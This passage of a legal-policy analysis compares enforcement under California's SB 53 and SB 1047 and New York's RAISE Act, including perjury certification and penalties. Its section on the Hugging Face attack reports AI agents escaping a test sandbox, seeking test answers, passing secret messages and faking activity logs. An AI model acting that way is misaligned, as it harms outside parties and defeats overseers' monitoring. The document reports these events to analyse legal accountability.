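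A company can also change its promises. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. A developer might therefore drop a test from its protocol, release a model the next day, and disclose the change three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, but the law does not settle the question.

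There are still good reasons to enforce such promises. A company cannot easily complain that it did not understand a rule it wrote. The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing protocols voluntarily, so SB 53 could make existing commitments binding. And a company that weakens its protocol has to do so in public, where employees, customers and journalists can object.

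Public criticism has not stopped companies from weakening their commitments, though. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. SB 53's main source of enforceable duties can therefore shrink without any vote in the legislature. This doesn't show that the law caused the changes, since competition would be enough to explain them.

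SB 53 is close to the limited pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Both cover failing to publish or follow a protocol and making false statements about it. SB 53 adds incident reporting but leaves out imminent catastrophic risk, which Anthropic's proposal included. If a company follows a weak protocol, describes it honestly and has no incident to report, the attorney general has no claim under SB 53 even if a catastrophe looks likely.

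### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its own protocol began within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the allegation, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February.

It was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety protocol, the Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the protocol calls for safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

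OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It read the protocol as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this ability. But it acknowledged that the protocol's wording was "ambiguous" and that it relied on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

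The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the new model fell short, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the protocol was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI had instead explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the protocol "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

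If the safety report only explained what the protocol had always meant, OpenAI probably complied. If the report changed the protocol's meaning, OpenAI arguably made a material modification and had to publish it with a justification. Either way, the attorney general would have had a harder case than one about a test that never happened. To win under OpenAI's reading of the protocol, the state would have had to show that the model had long-range autonomy, against the judgment of OpenAI's experts and without an agreed way to measure it.

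SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous protocol. Courts must interpret the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, but a protocol is a company document, not part of the act. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could do the same here. A judge could instead decide that it is unfair to penalize a company for breaking an unclear promise, but that would give every developer a reason to write unclearly.

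The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that OpenAI complied, because the office may have investigated privately, decided the case was too difficult, or had other priorities.

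### New York's law before and after the amendments

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have let New York enforce much more before any harm occurred. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, it would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The law firm Willkie (2025) writes that the attorney general could have sought penalties for violations, as well as "injunctive or declaratory relief".

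None of this required harm to have occurred. The attorney general could have sued over a newly released model on the ground that its risks were unreasonable, and asked a court to penalize the company and stop the release. Each draft of SB 1047 discussed above restricted one of those powers to cases of harm or imminent risk. On paper, New York's governor signed the strongest pre-harm enforcement provisions of the three bills, but on the understanding that the legislature would replace them.

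The June version also had a wider reporting duty. According to Willkie's summary, a "safety incident" included an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer could have had to report a near miss. But the rule on false statements was narrower in one way, since it covered only those a developer made "knowingly", according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

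The amendments of March 2026 replaced all of this with the list from SB 53. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary for the insurance industry, describes a civil action for a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or fails to report an incident. The amended law also allows this action when a developer does not follow its own protocol. Whether either state can act against a dangerous model before harm therefore depends on what the company promised.

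The amended law still contains a ban on operating, but it does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its ownership and contact statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A company with a reckless but honestly described safety plan can meet both conditions.

IRMI's summary of the penalty clause doesn't mention injunctions, but as in California, an older statute may allow them in some cases. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law. That might cover a company that kept ignoring its protocol, though it might not cover one that skipped a single test.

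### Who seeks the penalties in New York

The Department of Financial Services cannot impose the RAISE Act's penalties of $1 million and $3 million on its own authority, and a company can contest them in court. IRMI's summary of the clause gives the civil action to the attorney general, and Morrison Foerster also describes these as penalties that the attorney general can seek. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* wrongly states that the department can assess them itself.

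The mistake is understandable because the department does most of the day-to-day supervision. Its new office receives incident reports and risk summaries, collects fees, publishes a list of the developers that have filed, and can pass reports to the attorney general. It can also write rules, which Cooley notes may include "additional reporting or publication requirements".

That power could let New York expand what it enforces without passing another law. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish or send a document that the act requires. If the department validly required a new document, such as a detailed list of completed tests, the attorney general could presumably seek a penalty from a developer that failed to provide it. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power to add duties.

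### How a violation would come to light

Enforcing a rule before harm occurs depends heavily on information, because no accident alerts the authorities. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on what companies disclose.

| Source of information | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol and model reports | Public | Public |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | To the Department of Financial Services |
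| Incident reports | To the Office of Emergency Services | To the Department of Financial Services |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for safety staff | No |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No |

Broken promises are easiest to find in public documents when the promises are specific. A large frontier developer's transparency report must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. If the protocol promised tests by outside biologists and the report describes none, any careful reader can notice. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on this kind of comparison. But the developer can redact trade secrets and security information. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the right to see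 the full version on request, but SB 53 does not, so the state may need a subpoena.

Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for internal models. Companies send their risk summaries for those models to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but they would have to learn of it first. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

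Employees are therefore the most likely source of evidence that a company lied about its tests. SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The employee can go directly to the attorney general. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally show the disclosures to its officers and directors every quarter.

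An employee who alleges retaliation must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief quickly, and an appeal does not suspend the order. These rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who sees a falsified result has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

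New York has no such rules for AI developers. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law, but it does not require companies to set up an anonymous channel for safety concerns.

Audits would help because auditors look for violations that no employee reports, but New York did not enact an audit requirement. The legislature dropped it before passing the bill, so the March amendments did not remove it. Both Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mistakenly describe an annual independent audit as part of the law Hochul signed in December 2025.

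### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED, the models appear to have been looking for the answers to their test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face detected it.

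California concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53, although it looked like the kind of event the law was written for. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the attack had not caused a catastrophe. A spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

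KQED gave a further reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion may not apply here. SB 53 requires a report when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. In late August, after the hearing, researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs seems like a clear example of deceiving the developer's monitors.

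The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. People will disagree about whether an attack on one company by hundreds of uncontrolled agents meets that test. That was a reasonable question for a court, and the Office of Emergency Services may have answered it before the most relevant facts were public.

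New York's amended law copies most of California's definitions, so it would probably have led to the same argument. The June 2025 version would have given the state a better case, because an escape of this kind is good evidence that a developer cannot reliably contain its models.

Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress and had an interest in defending his bill, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill's final text would have required reasonable care, annual audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours, and it allowed the main penalty when a violation harmed property. But the attorney general would still have had to prove that OpenAI violated one of those duties. Newsom's office answered criticism like Wiener's by noting that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and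 needs".

In August, OpenAI itself asked for an update, calling on California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. He also quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems and thought the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might be necessary anyway. The proposal would make a real difference to enforcement because developers would have to monitor their models whether or not they had promised to do so.

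### Investigations and suits

Fifteen state attorneys general, none from California or New York, reacted before California's did. In a letter of August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. They wrote that such tests posed "an imminent risk of serious harm" until the company could show that it ran them responsibly. They relied on possible violations of state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but OpenAI could refuse the demand unless a court backed it.

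California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's "compliance with California laws" (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by providing little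 more than public information and redacted messages.

Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the state seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless. But the objection does little to rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

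The complaint's caption names the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, which lets the state act against conditions that interfere with the rights of a whole community. It does not name SB 53, even though some of the allegations closely resemble violations of that law. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading statements about safety and of a failure "to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 also requires a protocol to address the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use.

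Several explanations are possible. SB 53 applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and to promises in the published protocol, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business practices more generally. The older law also lets the state seek a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide. Xinhua reports that the state wants such an order as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation. Because the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful practices, the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

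Four nonprofits also turned to the older law earlier in November, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted without human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than money. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but unlike the attorney general, they have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

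By early December 2026, California's attorney general had not announced any suit for SB 53's own penalty, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. The lack of suits does not show that developers are complying. At the August hearing, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The legislature had no good way to find out, because audits were not mandatory and incident reports were confidential.

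## Certifying safety under penalty of perjury, and what replaced it

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act penalize companies but not the people who run them. Until August 2024, SB 1047 would also have put a senior officer at personal risk by requiring the officer to sign a certification under penalty of perjury. Opponents told startup founders that they could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. That was false, but an officer who signed carelessly would have taken a real risk.

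### What the officer had to sign

Under the California Legislature's July 3 draft, a developer had to file a certification no more than 30 days after first making a covered model available for commercial or public use. It had to file another every year for as long as the model stayed in use. Both went to the proposed Frontier Model Division. The chief technology officer or "a more senior corporate officer" had to sign the annual one, which had to include:

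- the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", how large they might be, and what the company's own assessment had found
- the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if the company followed it
- how the officer had checked compliance, including the documents the officer had read, the tests behind the certification, and contact details for any outside parties the officer had relied on
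- from 2028, the latest audit report

The paragraph on the 30-day certification did not say who had to sign it or what it had to contain beyond "compliance with the requirements of this section". The drafters probably meant the same signer and contents, since the bill's final text says so.

The phrase about compliance covered nearly all of the developer's safety duties, because they were in that section of the bill. Some were easy to check, such as giving the division a copy of the company's protocol, but others called for judgment, such as whether its safeguards were "reasonable" or whether the model posed "an unreasonable risk". The officer therefore had to certify facts, forecasts and something close to a legal opinion in a single document. Most of the dispute was about the forecasts, because it is much harder to say what would make a forecast false than what would make a statement about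 a completed test false.

### Certification before training

Earlier drafts called for a certification about a model that did not exist yet. Under the California Legislature's April 8 draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability such as enabling someone to make a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's safety duties but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make it had to take the bill's precautions but did not have to certify anything at that stage.

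Under the April draft, a developer that made "a good faith error" still counted as complying with the rules on the determination if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

By June 5, the determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption". The California Legislature's draft of that date now required the developer only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model would lack hazardous capabilities, and said this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". But the draft also put the annual certification and the one due after release under penalty of perjury, which had not expressly applied to either in April.

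In an analysis for a June 18 hearing, staff of the California Legislature's privacy committee listed removing the exemption among the committee's amendments, and the bill's June 20 text no longer contained it. From then on, the bill required certifications only after a model's release.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Under California's definition, which Public.Law's *Penal Code section 118* reproduces, a person who certifies something under penalty of perjury commits the crime by willfully presenting a "material matter" as true while knowing that it is false. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the standard instruction that judges read to juries, breaks this into elements. For a signed certificate, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

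- made the statement under penalty of perjury, in a situation where the law permits that, and knew it
- said the information was true while knowing it was false
- intended to certify falsely
- signed the certificate and delivered it to someone, intending it to circulate as true

The false information must also be material. In court proceedings, that means it would probably influence the outcome. The council warns in its notes that this definition does not suit legally required disclosure forms, so a judge in an AI case would have had to supply another one.

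A defendant who believed the statement was true is not guilty "even if the defendant's belief was mistaken". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, nobody can be convicted if the only proof of falsity is one other person's contradicting testimony. A single employee's word would not be enough without a document, a second witness or other support.

The sentence is two, three or four years, as Justia's *CA Penal Code § 126* (2024) sets out.

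Section 125 of the Penal Code, which FindLaw also reproduces, treats an "unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a known falsehood. An officer who flatly asserts something without knowing whether it is true may therefore commit perjury.

It is unclear how far this goes. In *People v. Bass* (1959), a California Court of Appeal case, Bass had testified at his trial for narcotics possession that a doctor gave him a prescription. The doctor denied ever meeting him. Bass said he had been drunk at the time and relied on what the prescription said. The court upheld his perjury conviction and remarked that, at the very least, he had spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which "might well constitute perjury". The court did not need this remark to decide the case, because it also accepted the trial judge's finding that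 Bass had lied. It distinguished him from someone who makes an honest mistake, and said that section 125 must be read together with the main definition. An officer who signs with a sincere but poorly founded belief therefore seems to have a defense, though one who signs with no belief either way may not.

### Three officers

Suppose the July text had become law and three companies had each released a covered model in 2026. A year later, each company's chief technology officer signs the annual certification. All three state that the company ran every test in its protocol, that the tests found no sign that the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that the remaining risk is low. Soon afterwards, someone uses each of the models to make such a virus.

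Ana, the first officer, had read the test results. The tests took place and found nothing, but they were too easy to reveal what the model could do. She described the tests truthfully and believed her estimate of the risk, though it was wrong, so she is not guilty of perjury. Her company might still face a civil suit over whether its tests were good enough.

Ben signed without opening the results. His staff had dropped half the tests to meet a launch date, and he neither knew nor asked. A prosecutor would argue under section 125 that he asserted something he did not know to be true. Ben would answer that he trusted his staff and so believed the tests were complete. The jury would have to decide whether he really believed that.

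The certification would have made Ben's position worse by requiring him to describe what he had read. He could have claimed that he had reviewed the test results, a simple lie that documents could expose, or admitted that he had reviewed nothing, in which case the regulator would have known immediately that his assurance was worth little.

Carla certified that the tests found nothing, although she had read a report that the model helped novices in six of ten trials. A prosecutor could prove perjury by showing that she saw the report, for example with an email in which she discussed it. A colleague's testimony about a conversation with her would not be enough on its own.

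Ben could have protected himself by writing, "My head of safety tells me that all the tests are complete," which would have been true if that was what he had heard. Section 125 therefore gives officers a reason to say how they know things, which makes a certification more honest, but it also encourages their lawyers to qualify every sentence, which could make the certification useless.

### The argument about jail

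Y Combinator made the best-known attack on the clause in a June 2024 open letter, which about 140 AI startups also signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The letter called this a standard of product liability that applied to no other product. But perjury is separate from product liability, and California law does not treat a failure to anticipate misuse as perjury.

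Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are incorrect predictions about how a model will perform. He compared the certification to a tax return or a driver's license application, where lying is also a crime. He was right about Ana and Carla. But he described perjury as "an intentional lie" and did not mention section 125, so founders could not learn about Ben's risk from his letter.

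Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered in August with a better argument than Y Combinator's. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and objected instead to what officers would have to certify. They would have to describe the size of possible harms and the chance that a protocol would fail, both of which are very uncertain. The firm predicted that this would have several effects:

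- **Fear of prosecution.** Officers would have to choose which risks to mention, and could face charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".
- **Over-disclosure.** Lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, "diluting their informational value".
- **Cost.** Large companies already have lawyers to handle such filings, while startups would have to hire expensive outside ones.

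The firm's point about omissions goes too far. The July text covered only harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", and an officer who leaves out a remote possibility has not stated something they know to be false. The firm also described the required state of mind as "willfulness", meaning a willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts, but the jury instruction requires an intent to certify falsely as well.

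The over-disclosure argument is stronger, and section 125 supports it. The firm cited a 2021 study of financial disclosures by Joost Impink and colleagues, which found that analysts made worse decisions as disclosure increased beyond a certain point. Something similar could easily happen to a regulator that receives 80 pages of possible catastrophes with no indication of which ones worry the company. The July text let the Frontier Model Division prescribe a format, which could reduce the problem.

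One statement in the letter was out of date. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that, to its knowledge, software developers had never before had to certify risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". The July text did not require certification before release. Developers had to assess a model before release, but the first certification was due up to 30 days after release, and the annual one applied only while the model was in use or available for use. The firm's statement would have been fair in April, but six weeks before the letter, the legislature had removed the requirement to certify before training.

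In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) asked how a team could declare under penalty of perjury what harms a model might cause when leading researchers did not know. He imagined a developer who adopts safeguards that seem reasonable, and "some aggressive prosecutor" who persuades a jury years later that they were not.

That describes a civil suit better than a perjury trial. If the attorney general sued the company, it would matter a great deal whether its safeguards were reasonable. In a perjury case, the jury must decide what the officer believed when signing, which later changes in expert opinion do not alter. Ng seems to have known this, because he suggested in the same letter that relying on expert advice would help show "no intent to lie". His first question also has a fairly simple answer, which is that an officer who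 does not know what harms a model might cause can say so.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, had gone further in May, when the bill still included the limited duty exemption. In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, he wrote that signing for the exemption would make developers criminally liable for what their users did. He supported this with two details from the record:

- The Frontier Model Division would write jury instructions, which he took to be instructions for perjury trials. They would cover such matters as the "rigor and detail" of a company's safety protocol.
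- The Senate Appropriations Committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the costs of the bill.

The first detail does not show what Ball thought it did. In the California Legislature's June 5 draft, which contains the factors he quoted, the instructions were for "actions involving violations of Section 22603", the section on safety duties. The division could only propose them to the Judicial Council, which could refuse. Perjury is a violation of the Penal Code and already has its own instruction. The listed factors, such as how a protocol compared with those of other companies, fit a civil suit about negligence and have little to do with whether someone lied.

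The second detail is accurate but weak evidence. Any bill that widens a crime could send more people to jail, and this bill's official summary acknowledged that it was "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". The committee's remark confirms that the bill carried criminal liability, which some supporters played down, but it does not suggest that the state expected to jail developers for what their users did.

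Brookings reviewed the dispute in September, after the clause was removed. It called the jail claim a misrepresentation and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them, because intent is hard to prove. It thought the clause mostly emphasized that the company had to tell the truth, and that removing it "might not make much difference". It gave no figures for this. It also implied that developers submitted their safety protocols under penalty of perjury, but the July text attached the penalty only to the certifications.

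### The risk that remained

No draft discussed here allowed a developer to be jailed for a mistaken prediction, despite claims to the contrary. Two other concerns were reasonable.

One is prosecutorial discretion. Brookings worried about "an ambitious prosecutor". SB 1047 gave civil enforcement of the safety duties to the attorney general, but perjury is an ordinary crime, and the elected district attorney in any of California's 58 counties can usually prosecute crimes committed in that county. After a disaster, the public would want someone to blame, and the officer who signed would be easy to identify. A prosecutor does not have to accept that Ana believed what she signed. She might win at trial, but only after spending several years and a great deal of money. The rule about corroboration gives her little protection, because the disaster would seem to show that her assurances were wrong.

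The other is that the clause might have discouraged people from building or releasing models. A company can pay an officer's legal bills but can't serve the officer's sentence, so even a small chance of jail might matter more to an executive than a large fine would to the company. A careful executive might refuse to sign, or might insist on reading the test results first, as the clause intended. Neither Ng nor Andreessen Horowitz offered evidence that refusal would be the more common response, and Wiener offered none that it would be rare.

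### Sarbanes-Oxley

Executives of American public companies have signed similar certifications since 2002. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual financial report. Under Section 302, they must vouch for the report's accuracy and the company's internal controls. Section 906 makes false certification a crime, with up to 10 years in prison for an officer who knows that the report does not comply and up to 20 for one who certifies it willfully, compared with a maximum of four years under SB 1047.

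The two certifications differ in ways that partly support the critics. Financial reports mostly describe the past, and outside auditors can check them against detailed accounting standards. SB 1047 would have required forecasts about a technology with few standards. The section 302 certification also includes the qualifier "based on the officer's knowledge", which the July text of SB 1047 lacked. Adding one would have removed much of Ben's risk without helping Carla, and it seems a more precise remedy than deleting the penalty.

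Prosecutions have been rare. The first chief executive to stand trial for false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, including two who had admitted to false certification, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005. Alison Frankel's Reuters column *Sarbanes-Oxley's lost promise* (2012) examined why prosecutors had made so little use of the criminal provision against chief executives in the act's first decade. This record makes mass prosecution of AI executives look unlikely. It also suggests that a senior officer who lies can often avoid conviction by saying that subordinates hid the truth.

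Civil enforcement has been more practical. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue officers who sign false certifications. The commission does not need a criminal conviction and can seek money from the officer personally. None of the three AI bills created a comparable penalty for an officer who signs a false safety statement, although such a penalty would have been an obvious compromise between jailing the officer and fining only the company.

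The evidence on whether certification made reports more accurate is mixed. The cleanest test came just before the act, when the commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to file sworn statements about their accounts by August 2002. Share prices should have moved if investors learned something from the statements. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found little reaction. But *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) found that bank shares rose when executives certified, and rose more for banks that outsiders found hard to assess. Hirtle's result may be more relevant to AI developers, which are also hard for outsiders to assess, though it comes from a few dozen companies.

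*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the act, companies made less use of accounting estimates to improve their profits but more often changed real business decisions for the same purpose, for example by cutting research spending. The act introduced many other reforms at once, and the scandals themselves had frightened executives, so nobody can say how much of this shift was due to certification. An AI developer's officers might similarly stop making false statements about a demanding safety protocol and adopt an easier one that they could truthfully certify.

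### The unsworn statement

In July 2024, Anthropic asked the legislature to drop the word "perjury", and the August 15 amendments did so. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the legislature printed the amended text on August 19.

The California Legislature's final text kept nearly all of the duty to report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign a statement every year and another within 30 days of first use or release. Each statement had to cover the same possible harms, the same risk that the protocol would prove insufficient, and the same account of how the officer had checked compliance. The statements now went to the attorney general and, in the largest change, were no longer signed under penalty of perjury.

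The officer might still have faced criminal charges after this change. Calvin wrote that the amended bill created "no new criminal liability" and that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply. Some of that law is criminal, although Brookings described it as "standard civil liability". Section 115 of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" with a public office. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a California appeals court applied the section to false records of fishing activity, so an AI company's safety statement might well count too. The amendment mainly helped officers who signed without checking. Carla could still have faced a felony charge, but Ben would probably have been safe, because section 115 requires knowledge and the special rule about unqualified statements is part of perjury law.

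The company itself faced little liability for a false statement. The final text prohibited "false or materially misleading statements" about a safety protocol only if they already violated the Unfair Competition Law or another state law. The July draft had contained this rule alongside the perjury clause, so the rule was not a replacement for that clause. The main penalty applied only after harm or when risk was imminent, and it would often be difficult to show that a false document, rather than the dangerous model it described, had caused either. Otherwise, the attorney general could seek an injunction, such as an order to correct the statement, or use those existing laws.

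### False statements under SB 53

SB 53 does not require any officer to certify compliance. Instead, it prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the legislature added the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements while narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns". The exception protects companies from the outcome Y Combinator had warned about, because a reasonable prediction that turns out wrong does not violate the law.

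However, a false statement is exempt only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. If Ben sincerely but carelessly assumed that the tests were complete, and his company announced that they were, the statement was made in good faith but probably wasn't reasonable. The company could owe a penalty even though a jury might acquit Ben of perjury. SB 53 therefore covers more false statements than the perjury clause did, though it penalizes only the company. The state can also prove its case more easily, because civil cases have a lower standard of proof.

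The law also does not specify whose good faith counts for the exception. Suppose a communications manager writes that all the tests are complete because a colleague said so, while the safety team knows they are not. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so the state could reasonably argue that the company knew the statement was false. The company could respond that the manager was honest and had no reason to doubt the claim. SB 1047 largely avoided this problem by requiring one senior person to sign and explain how they had checked.

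An individual may still be at risk under section 115 for a document the company files with the state, such as an incident report or a summary of the risks from internal use. Section 115 would not cover a false claim in a blog post, because the company does not file the post with a public office.

### False statements under the RAISE Act

None of the versions of New York's bill discussed here had a perjury clause. The June 2025 text banned knowingly false statements, and that ban would have covered Carla's company but probably not Ben's if nobody responsible knew about the missing tests. The March 2026 amendments adopted SB 53's rule, which made it easier for the state to prove a case over false statements.

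As in California, the company owes the penalty, and older criminal law applies to individuals. New York's Penal Law makes it a misdemeanor to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains a false statement, and a felony if the person intended to defraud the state. Criminal liability for false filings matters more in New York than in California because developers must file more documents there.

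The table assumes that each officer's false or mistaken statement appears in a document or announcement the law covers, and that the statement itself caused no harm. It leaves out other violations, such as the failure of Ben's company to run the tests.

| Version | Ana, who was wrong | Ben, who did not check | Carla, who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | No perjury | Possible perjury by Ben | Perjury by Carla |
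| SB 1047, final text | No penalty | Injunction against the company | Injunction against the company; possible felony by Carla |
| SB 53 | No penalty if her belief was reasonable | Penalty for the company | Penalty for the company; possible felony by Carla if she filed the statement with the state |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | No penalty | Probably no penalty | Penalty for the company; possible crime by Carla if she filed the statement with the state |
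| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | No penalty if her belief was reasonable | Penalty for the company | Penalty for the company; possible crime by Carla if she filed the statement with the state |

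## Penalties set as a share of training cost

SB 1047's largest penalty for developers had no dollar limit. A developer could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train its model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar rule, but its drafters dropped the percentages before the legislature passed the bill.

### The formula

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), priced the computing power at "average market prices of cloud compute at the time of training". Cloud compute is computing power that companies rent by the hour. For a first violation, the maximum was therefore:

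0.10 × chip-hours used in training × average rental price per chip-hour

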